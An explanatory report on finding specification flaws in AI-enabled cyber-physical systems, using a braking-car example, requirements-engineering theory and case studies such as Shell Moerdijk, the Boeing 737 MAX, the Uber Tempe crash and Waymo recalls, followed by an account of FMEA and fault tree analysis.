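# Finding specification flaws in AI-enabled cyber-physical systems before they cause accidents

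## Failures, flaws and specifications: the basic ideas

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Cars, aircraft, surgical robots, power grids and chemical plants are now all examples. Many of their accidents begin when something breaks, and engineers have well-tried methods for dealing with those. In other accidents, every part works as its designers specified, but the system still injures someone because the specification was wrong or incomplete. Finding these mistakes before they cause harm is part of safety engineering, but much of the vocabulary for it comes from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and writing down what a system should do.

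### A car that brakes for a pedestrian

For example, in a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera photographs the road many times a second. Software searches each picture for people and estimates how far away they are. When someone is close and in the way, a controller commands the brakes and the car slows. The software then repeats the calculation on the next picture, taken from slightly nearer. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a feedback control loop. Much of the loop lies outside the software. The tyres, wet leaves on the road and the pedestrian's next step all help determine whether a given command is good enough.

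A learned component now usually does the step from picture to "pedestrian". Its behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that engineers wrote. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) built a small version of such a car in a driving simulator. A neural network detects pedestrians and assigns a confidence to each detection, and a controller with fixed rules brakes when a detection is near enough and its confidence is high enough. Some controllers also contain learned components.

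A conventional software component has a written description of what it should do, whereas the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). There may be no document that specifies whether the detector should handle a small child in fog.

### Loss, hazard and risk

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system want to prevent, such as a dead or injured pedestrian, a hurt passenger or a wrecked car. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. For the braking car, one hazard is being closer to a pedestrian than its stopping distance. The pedestrian may still jump out of the way, so the hazard does not always lead to a loss. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, separates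 the two ideas because designers can control only the hazard. For example, they can prevent a chemical plant from releasing toxic gas, but they cannot control the wind that carries the gas towards a town.

Leveson and Thomas also warn against listing "brake failure" as a hazard. Brake failure is one cause of a hazard, and analysts who start from it tend to overlook other causes of the same dangerous state.

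The National Academies define risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. Safety in this sense is a matter of degree. The definition is sensible but awkward to apply to design mistakes, because a mistake nobody has noticed has no known frequency. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) drops probability from the definition and judges risk by how well the system's controls keep it out of hazardous states.

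### When nothing has failed

Suppose the controller commands full braking, but a hydraulic line leaks and the car hits the pedestrian. This is a component failure, which means a part did not do what its own specification requires.

Now suppose that every part works as specified. A child steps into the road, and the detector outputs "pedestrian" with 40 per cent confidence. The controller ignores any detection below 50 per cent, because its designers did not want the car to brake for shadows, so the car does not brake and hits the child. The brakes would have worked, the controller applied its rule, and the detector still has the average accuracy that its developers accepted. The accident results from a system-level specification flaw, which is a missing, wrong or conflicting requirement or assumption that lets the whole system become unsafe although each part meets its specification.

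The percentages are only illustrative, but Bennaceur and colleagues found this pattern in one of their simulated experiments. They held weather and clothing contrast fixed and varied only the pedestrian's size. Their system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger braking, while its detection of adults stayed comparatively stable.

A detector that misses a child has failed in the everyday sense, but whether it has failed in the technical sense depends on whether its specification covered children. That can be hard to settle if the specification is a set of photographs with few children in it. The car industry has separate terms for these possibilities. Its international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), distinguishes an insufficiency of specification from a performance insufficiency, and both from the faults covered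 by an older standard.

Failures and hazards can also occur separately. An engine that loses some power has failed, usually without endangering anyone. A car travelling too fast for the fog is in a hazardous state even though nothing has broken. Software hazards normally arise without a failure, as in the car example, because code does not wear out. According to Leveson, software contributes to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a system where that behaviour is unsafe, and most software-related losses today come from errors in the requirements. Leveson's sources for the second claim are a 2012 book and a 1992 study, so the present share is uncertain, though the mechanism is hardly disputed.

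### The relation between specification, world and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave requirements engineering a compact way to talk about all this in the 1990s. Zave dates the mature version to their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". In the notation that Bennaceur and colleagues use, it reads:

D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, S the specification and D the set of assumptions about the world. The line means that whenever D and S are both true, R must also be true. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses E instead of D and a slightly different entailment symbol, and adds that R must be deducible from E and S with no further knowledge of the world.

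The three letters stand for different kinds of statement. A requirement states what we want to be true of the world outside the machine, such as that nobody gets run over. An assumption states what is true of the world whatever the machine does. A specification may mention only what the machine can directly sense or control. The machine's boundary is partly a matter of choice. Jackson defines the machine as the thing being built and counts everything already given as its environment. If the brake controller is being built, then the detector, the brakes and the road are all part of the environment, and the argument for the car might run as follows.

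- R: if a pedestrian is in the car's path, the car stops before reaching them.
- S: when the detector outputs a pedestrian within 25 metres at 50 per cent confidence or more, command full braking within half a second.
- D1: every pedestrian in the path is there, and the detector outputs them with at least that confidence, by the time the car is 25 metres away.
- D2: under full braking the car slows by at least 8 metres per second every second.
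- D3: the car travels at no more than 50 km/h, which is about 13.9 metres per second.

The stopping distance is the distance covered before braking starts plus the distance covered while braking, or v·t + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. Here that gives 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / 16, or about 19 metres. Since this is less than 25 metres, R follows. On a slippery road where the car can decelerate at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is about 31 metres, so the car hits the pedestrian even though the controller still meets S.

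Writing out the argument has already exposed a problem with D1. It is false whenever someone steps out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead, and if the car is travelling at 50 km/h, no controller could then satisfy R. Either the car must drive more slowly past parked vans or the engineers must accept a weaker requirement.

The words in a specification also need clear meanings. Jackson asks for a "designation" of every basic term, meaning a rule for recognising the thing in the real world. His example of what can go wrong without one is a control-panel light at Three Mile Island that showed whether a valve's electromagnet had current, not whether the valve was shut. Similarly, a designation of "pedestrian" would have to settle whether the term covers a person on a scooter or in a wheelchair. With a learned detector, the people who label the training pictures in effect decide this one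 picture at a time, perhaps without ever writing the rule down.

### Four kinds of flaw

If every part meets S and someone still gets hurt, the relation allows only a few explanations. The deduction may contain an error, so that R does not follow even when D is true. Careful checking can find that error. Other flaws are harder to find because they are in the statements the deduction starts from or in the requirement R itself.

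An assumption about the world may be false. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, gives the example of a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to set off. Software cannot sense what the driver wants, so the designers assume that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, and that pressing it raises the engine speed. They therefore specify that the handbrake releases when the engine speed rises. The deduction is sound, but the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the handbrake can release when nobody has touched the pedal. Van Lamsweerde finds the flaw by negating each doubtful assumption and asking what could make the negation true. Assumptions about what people will do, or about conditions that designers merely expect, often prove false under this test, while those that rest on natural laws hold. For the pedestrian detector,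 the weak assumption was about visibility. Bennaceur and colleagues found that in 50 per cent fog it consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late, though they made only five runs of each.

A requirement may be missing. Suppose R is the only requirement on the car, and the car brakes hard for every shadow. The car satisfies R, but the lorry behind runs into it. D is true, the parts meet S, and the formal relation is intact, but no requirement covers the traffic behind. Such gaps can also arise between two functions that are each reasonable alone, as in ISO's example of a parking brake that activates while the automated driving function is in control.

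Once engineers add a requirement against needless hard braking, they may find that it conflicts with another requirement. When Bennaceur and colleagues changed their detection model and its confidence thresholds, the car missed fewer children but braked unnecessarily more often. Van Lamsweerde's version of the relation rules out contradictions by requiring all the statements to be consistent with one another. Without this condition, an inconsistent set of statements would "prove" every requirement, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Many practical conflicts are not outright contradictions and depend on the design. Bennaceur and colleagues also tried a controller that brakes gently from 30 per cent confidence and fully above 85 per cent. In scenarios where the original car had hit the child every time, the new one did so in 2 of 25 runs, without any retraining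 of the detector. This test used one detector and a simulated road, so it is more an illustration than a measurement, but it suggests that the all-or-nothing braking rule had made the conflict worse.

Finally, a correct requirement may be applied in the wrong context. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars in Washington state with an anti-theft device that disabled the car if it moved with the engine off. This rule is sensible on a street, but parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them and tow trucks had to pull them off the boat. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) makes the same point with a password lock that works in an office but fails in a care home, where the residents cannot remember their passwords and share them. Logically, this is another false assumption, but it deserves a separate name because the assumption was true in the original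 context, so someone has to check it again each time the system moves to a new place or use. For automated vehicles, engineers record the permitted conditions, such as the roads, weather and speeds they designed the system for, as the operational design domain. The braking argument above applies only to dry roads at 50 km/h or less.

These categories overlap. If a car fails to detect a child in fog, the flaw could be a false assumption about visibility, a missing requirement to slow down when visibility is poor, or the decision to let the car drive in fog. The label matters mainly because it suggests a repair. Engineers can change the specification, the requirement or the domain. Narrowing the domain is often the easiest way to make the argument true again, but it makes the car less useful.

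### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that engineers built the system as specified, and validation means checking that they specified the right thing. Easterbrook divides each into two checks. In verification, engineers check that the program satisfies the specification S, and that S together with the facts about the world D yields the requirements R. In validation, they check that they have found and understood all the relevant requirements and facts about the world.

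Easterbrook's example, which goes back to Jackson, is reverse thrust on an aircraft. The requirement is that reverse thrust be available only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense that directly, so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if sensors on the wheels send pulses. This meets the requirement under two assumptions, that the sensors pulse exactly when the wheels turn and that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software will pass tests with any pattern of pulses, and the requirement follows logically from the specification and the assumptions. But the second assumption can fail on a very wet runway, where the wheels may slide without turning, as they did at Warsaw in 1993. Reverse thrust then stays off when the pilots need it.

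Verification could not have revealed this flaw, because it took the false statement about the wheels as a premise. Even a million more test cases with simulated pulses would have raised confidence without testing that premise. Trials on real runways can expose false assumptions, but no trial programme covers every condition. Simulators also depend on their builders' assumptions. If the engineers leave out fog, the simulator's tests cannot reveal that a car fails in fog.

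Validation also depends more on judgment than verification does. Easterbrook regards verification as objective, at least in principle, and possible to automate, whereas two competent people can disagree about whether an assumption is true or a requirement is complete. Validation gets harder late in a project. Leveson argues that changing requirements at that stage costs so much that teams come under pressure not to find serious problems, and that safety work then turns into showing that the finished design is acceptable.

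Risk management is proactive when engineers look for hazards in the design and its assumptions before any incident happens. For the braking car, that means asking how ice affects D2, and whether the car will ever drive on ice, before the 25-metre figure is final.

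## How specification flaws have led to accidents and recalls

Accident investigations are the best source on how specification flaws arise, because investigators can work out which assumptions the designers made and when each one stopped being true. They also make the flaws look easier to find than they were, since the assumption that clearly mattered after the accident was one of hundreds before it.

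### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. The blast injured two workers and threw debris up to 800 metres. Operators were restarting part of the plant after replacing its catalyst, a bed of metal-containing pellets that speeds up a reaction. The procedure required them to warm the pellets first by circulating hot liquid ethylbenzene through the reactors. The pellets had to be thoroughly wet so that the liquid could carry heat away.

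The procedure was based on the assumption that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst. That assumption came from a 1977 test at 130°C with the catalyst then in use, according to KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, an account by the Dutch engineers' institute. The plant and the catalyst had both changed since. *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure* (Marsh, 2023) explains that the new pellets contained more metal in oxidised form, that the supplier had not explicitly reported the new formulation, and that nobody repeated the test. Shell did have a test programme for runaway reactions, in which heat speeds up a reaction that then produces more heat. But the programme left this reaction out because the company considered ethylbenzene inert, a Shell safety engineer later explained in a talk summarised in KIVI's *Boom what happened*.

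In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson reconstructs the physical events from the Dutch Safety Board's official report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015). The flow of nitrogen, which helps to spread the liquid ethylbenzene, was too low. The second reactor needed about 22 tons of ethylbenzene an hour, but the flow dropped almost to zero twice in the last hour before the accident. Parts of the catalyst bed dried out. There the ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets, and the heat could not escape. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots. A further reaction then began to release gas, and the pressure rose.

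Meanwhile the liquid in a separation vessel, which divides liquid from gas, rose above its maximum level. An automatic protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. The system worked as designed, but closing the outlet also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to control, and the reactor exploded. The separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later.

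Two of the four kinds of flaw combined here. The claim that ethylbenzene was inert had been correct for the old catalyst, but Shell reused it in a new context. The protection system also had to keep liquid out of the flare and give gas a way out, and these requirements conflicted. Each is reasonable, and a plant can satisfy both in an ordinary restart.

Leveson concludes that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels burst. Marsh gives more weight to the control room. An operator who thought the heating was too slow sped it up by hand, and did not reopen the gas outlet after the liquid had returned to its normal level. These actions contributed to the explosion, but alarms were sounding regularly and flows were fluctuating widely, as they had in earlier restarts. A design that relies on someone noticing a closed gas outlet in those conditions makes a doubtful assumption about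 people. Marsh also lists among the root causes an earlier, similar incident at a sister plant that the company did not investigate adequately.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To make it handle more like earlier 737s, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

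MCAS depended on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle became too large while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If the pilots countered the movement and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

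On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, traced the error to a repair shop that had miscalibrated the sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. On the Ethiopian flight, a sensor began giving false readings shortly after take-off, and MCAS again pushed the nose down repeatedly.

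A component therefore failed in both crashes, which makes them less pure examples of specification flaws than Moerdijk. But a single bad sensor should not be able to bring down an airliner, and MCAS responded to the false readings as Boeing had specified. The KNKT listed Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond among the contributing factors. Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement quickly and correct it with a procedure they already knew. Under that assumption, relying on a single sensor seemed acceptable and the design met the certification requirements.

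In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined why Boeing's own tests had not exposed the mistake. Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots by putting test pilots in a simulator and moving the stabiliser unexpectedly, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause such a movement. In the real flights, the same sensor also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots therefore had to diagnose the stabiliser problem in much harder conditions than those Boeing had tested.

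Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds, as it had assumed. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic", according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of evidence applied in the wrong context. Boeing argued to regulators that the success of its MCAS flight-control system in the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX. But the MAX version had important differences that pilots were not told about. For example, the tanker's version, unlike the MAX version, compared readings from two sensors.

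Investigators disagree about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, focused on MCAS. The NTSB agreed MCAS had contributed but objected that the report included too little about how the crew handled the emergency, and it thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The disagreement affects how to divide responsibility, but it hardly changes the diagnosis of the design. Boeing changed the specification so that MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and cannot command more movement than the pilots can counter with the control column.

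### The Uber crash in Tempe

Most recorded major accidents from specification flaws involved conventional software and equipment. Systems with learned components have been on the roads for a much shorter time, and many of their documented flaws were discovered without anyone being hurt. The best-documented exception occurred on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

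The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the driving system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
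| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and held back its response for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Perception was part of the problem, since the system never classified her as a pedestrian. But it had detected something in the road more than five seconds before the impact, and several design decisions made its uncertain classification fatal.

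Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her steady movement across the road to predict where she was going. The designers had also not included a requirement to handle pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although the car was meant for city streets. Even a correct classification might therefore not have led the system to predict that she would keep crossing.

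The one-second delay came from a conflict between requirements, like the one in the braking example. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. So when the system detected an emergency, it waited one second while it checked the hazard or the human took over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually.

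A rough calculation shows how the delay may have affected the impact speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19 metres per second. A car that brakes over a distance d at a deceleration a reduces the square of its speed by 2ad. If the car had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached her at a little under 20 mph. The true speed would have been higher because brakes take time to build up force, but immediate braking would still have made the impact less severe.

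Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and a few months earlier it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, leaving a single operator as the last safeguard. That operator was watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, so Uber's design was wrong to assume that operators would stay attentive. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

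### Waymo and the school buses

More recent cases involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Because Waymo owns all its cars, a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they may drive. Waymo files a report on each recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. These reports are valuable because they describe the cars' behaviour and the repair, though they are brief and written by Waymo.

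American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo designed its cars to do this and also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and deployed it widely in mid-September. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as impeding the bus. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

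The conflict between these two requirements had apparently existed before the August release. The software already had features for not impeding priority vehicles, but they did not produce this behaviour until the new predictions created a situation in which the requirements conflicted. Engineers who tested only the new prediction method, such as by measuring how often its forecasts were right, could have found an improvement and still missed the effect on school buses.

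The evidence points mainly to the specification, because the law requires a car stopped for a school bus to wait even if it really is blocking the bus. Waymo's repair fits this reading, since the software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying still for a bus with active signals. STPA, a hazard analysis method, and formal checks of requirements both look for conflicts of this sort. The mistaken judgement that the car was in the way might also count as a prediction error. Developers often use learned components for prediction, but Waymo does not state in the filing whether a learned component made this judgement.

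In the first known event, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of an incident in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

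Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour. It knew of 12 citations, issued between 25 September and 14 November. The company also pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which reduces the risk but should not be relied on with children nearby. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, described a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road. The district had documented 19 violations by 24 November. That day, NHTSA official Tanya Topka asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

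### Whether the school-bus fix worked

The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows why repairing one flaw may not be enough. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction from a school bus stopped correctly. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the cars, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still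 out.

The November update dealt with cars that moved off because their software judged them to be in the way. In this case, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer, and the design allowed that single mistake to release a car that had already stopped for a possible school bus. The design seems to have relied on a false assumption about the reliability of remote assistants, although the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which gives Waymo's comparison with human drivers some plausibility, but one bus stop cannot establish a rate. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

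On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents.

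Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations does not show that Waymo's cars stopped passing school buses illegally, because a car can do so without being cited.

NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents happened after the update does not show whether the update helped, either. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the update, whereas almost a year passed between the update and the query. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the rate per mile had dropped sharply. A fair comparison would need the number of encounters with stopped school buses in each period, and would need to separate incidents with the original cause from those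 with a new one. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA is keeping even the total number of incidents confidential.

### Flooded roads and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May, describes the same defect in 3,791 vehicles, which may slow but not stop on faster roads when they detect a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

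In this case perception seems to have mostly worked. The car detected the water but responded inadequately, which points to a missing or wrong requirement for what it should do about possible deep water. The word "potentially" in Waymo's description also allows for the possibility that the software may have detected the flood but underestimated the danger, since depth is hard to judge from the water's surface. But a designer still has to decide what a car should do when it cannot tell how deep the water is, and that decision belongs in the specification.

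Waymo's first fix was to narrow the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it began using weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, to keep them away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall. With the restriction, passengers' safety depends on the assumption that forecasts and maps will identify the dangerous roads in time, instead of an assumption about how the car responds to flooding.

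The recall over motorway construction zones is harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. This suggests a failure to perceive the signs, or at least to recognise what they meant. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars noticed and responded to closures.

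Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said in the filing that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Wrong priorities are a specification flaw, because the car could recognise the cones and still drive between them, whereas failing to recognise the zone is a perception problem. The "and/or" leaves unclear how many of the seven cars had which problem, or whether some had both.

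The remedy addressed both explanations. Waymo improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which helps even when recognition is poor. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began updating them on 16 June, resumed motorway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

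Waymo responded to the Phoenix incidents with new measures, but a month later its cars entered construction zones again in a different way. As with the school buses, engineers who fix only the sequence of events they have seen may leave other ways for the same hazard to occur.

### How common are specification flaws?

Cases chosen because they illustrate specification flaws cannot show how common such flaws are. Surveys of causes give a somewhat better indication. Leveson cites a 1992 study by Robyn Lutz for the claim that most software-related losses come from requirements errors. Lutz analysed 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She separated the errors that could endanger the spacecraft from the rest and traced each to its source.

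The safety-related software errors that Lutz studied on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Lutz traced 62 per cent of the safety-related errors in what the software did on Voyager, and 79 per cent on Galileo, to failures to recognise or understand requirements. Misunderstood hardware specifications were the main source of safety-related errors in how the software exchanged data with other parts.

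These are shares of the errors that engineers caught on the ground, not shares of accidents. The sample also contains only errors that survived until late testing. Programmers would have found many simple coding mistakes by then, so requirements errors may make up a larger share of what remains. This may matter less for predicting losses, because the errors that survive testing are the ones that can cause accidents. But Lutz studied only two spacecraft from one organisation, which is a narrow base for a claim about software in general.

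The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, examined 34 incidents in *Out of Control*, its guide to why industrial control systems go wrong. It classified each incident by the stage of the system's life at which the primary cause arose.

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 21% |
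| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44 per cent figure represents 15 of the 34 incidents, which were not a random sample of all control-system incidents. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 29 and 61 per cent, and the Health and Safety Executive itself warns against generalising from so few. A study like this includes only incidents that someone reported and investigated, and investigators may look harder for a design explanation when they find no broken part. Choosing one primary cause also takes judgement. Moerdijk could be classed under specification, because the protection system could trap gas, or under changes after commissioning, because of the new catalyst.

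The incidents attributed to later changes probably include some specification flaws in the sense used here, since a change can make an old assumption false. Counting them would raise the 44 per cent figure. Some of the specification cases may have involved parts that broke because a reliability requirement was set too low, and excluding those would lower it.

Both surveys are decades old, and neither covers learned components. Robotaxi incidents have different selection problems. The school bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, so the violation left evidence that a similar mistake elsewhere might not. Waymo also decides how to describe the cause in its recall filings. A count of those filings would therefore depend on what cameras recorded and what police and the company noticed, as well as on how often the cars made mistakes.

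## How traditional risk assessment works and what its numbers leave out

Traditional risk assessment consists mostly of four methods: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers developed them between the 1940s and the 1970s, when relays, valves and people controlled much of what software controls now. The methods are still standard because they work well when the main danger is that something will break. But analysts can use them only if they already know such things as how the system's parts fail or how it should behave, and a specification flaw is often a mistake in that knowledge.

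### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA starts from a list of the system's parts. For each part, a team writes down its failure modes, meaning the ways it can stop doing its job, and works out what each one would do to the rest of the system. Many teams then score every failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often they expect it and how likely it is to go unnoticed. They multiply the three scores to rank what to fix first, but the product is not a probability. For the braking car, a few rows might look like this.

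| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Sends no picture | Car does not brake for pedestrians | Warning to the driver |
| Brake line | Leaks | Car takes longer to stop | Second brake circuit |
| Controller | Stops running | Car does not brake for pedestrians | Automatic restart |
| Detector | Misses a pedestrian | Car does not brake for that pedestrian | Driver |

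The finished table thoroughly records what happens when one part fails. It covers combinations of failures less well, because the team considers failures one at a time. It also has no row for a controller that ignores a pedestrian detected with 40 per cent confidence, because the controller is designed to ignore such detections and so has not failed.

The table has a row for a missed pedestrian, but its single score covers both an adult at noon and a child in fog. The team could split the row if someone already suspected that the pedestrian's size and the weather matter.

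### Fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis works backward from an unwanted outcome to its causes. H. A. Watson developed it at Bell Laboratories in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Analysts choose one outcome, called the top event, and ask what could directly cause it. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, or an AND gate if all of them must happen together. They repeat this for each cause until they reach basic events for which they have data, such as a sensor failure.

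Take a car that detects pedestrians with two redundant sensors and one computer. The top event is that the car is moving but would not brake for a pedestrian in its path. This happens if the computer fails or if both sensors fail. Suppose each sensor fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and the computer at 10⁻⁶. For an hour's drive, the probabilities are:

- both sensors fail: 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸
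- the computer fails: 10⁻⁶
- the top event: 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁶

The car therefore loses its protection about once in a million hours, nearly always because the computer fails. A designer can use this to see that a third sensor would reduce this rate by only about 1 per cent, while a computer that failed half as often would almost halve it.

The calculation simplifies by assuming that failure rates stay constant, that either sensor is good enough alone, and that both sensors work at the start of the hour. If the car checked its sensors only every 100 hours, the chance that both had failed by the next check would be about 10⁻⁴. That averages 10⁻⁶ an hour, as much as the computer contributes.

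The most doubtful simplification is that the sensors fail independently. Mud can cover both, and a mechanic's mistake or a fault in a shared power supply can disable both. Engineers call these common causes. If only 5 per cent of sensor failures affect both sensors, the pair fails together at 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. That is 500 times the rate calculated by assuming independence and five times the computer's failure rate. Careful analysts estimate this percentage instead of assuming it is zero.

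This calculation omits the braking car's specification flaw, the 50 per cent confidence threshold. In fog thick enough to push the detector's confidence in a pedestrian below that level, the car would not brake, even though every part does its job. If the car enters such fog about once in 1,000 hours, the rate of the top event becomes 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁶ an hour, and the flaw contributes about a thousand times as much as all the hardware. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, a car would enter such fog about ten times a day.

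This comparison assumes that the flaw acts every time the car meets such fog. If it acted only one time in a hundred, it would still contribute ten times as much as the hardware. The two would contribute equally if the flaw acted about one time in a thousand.

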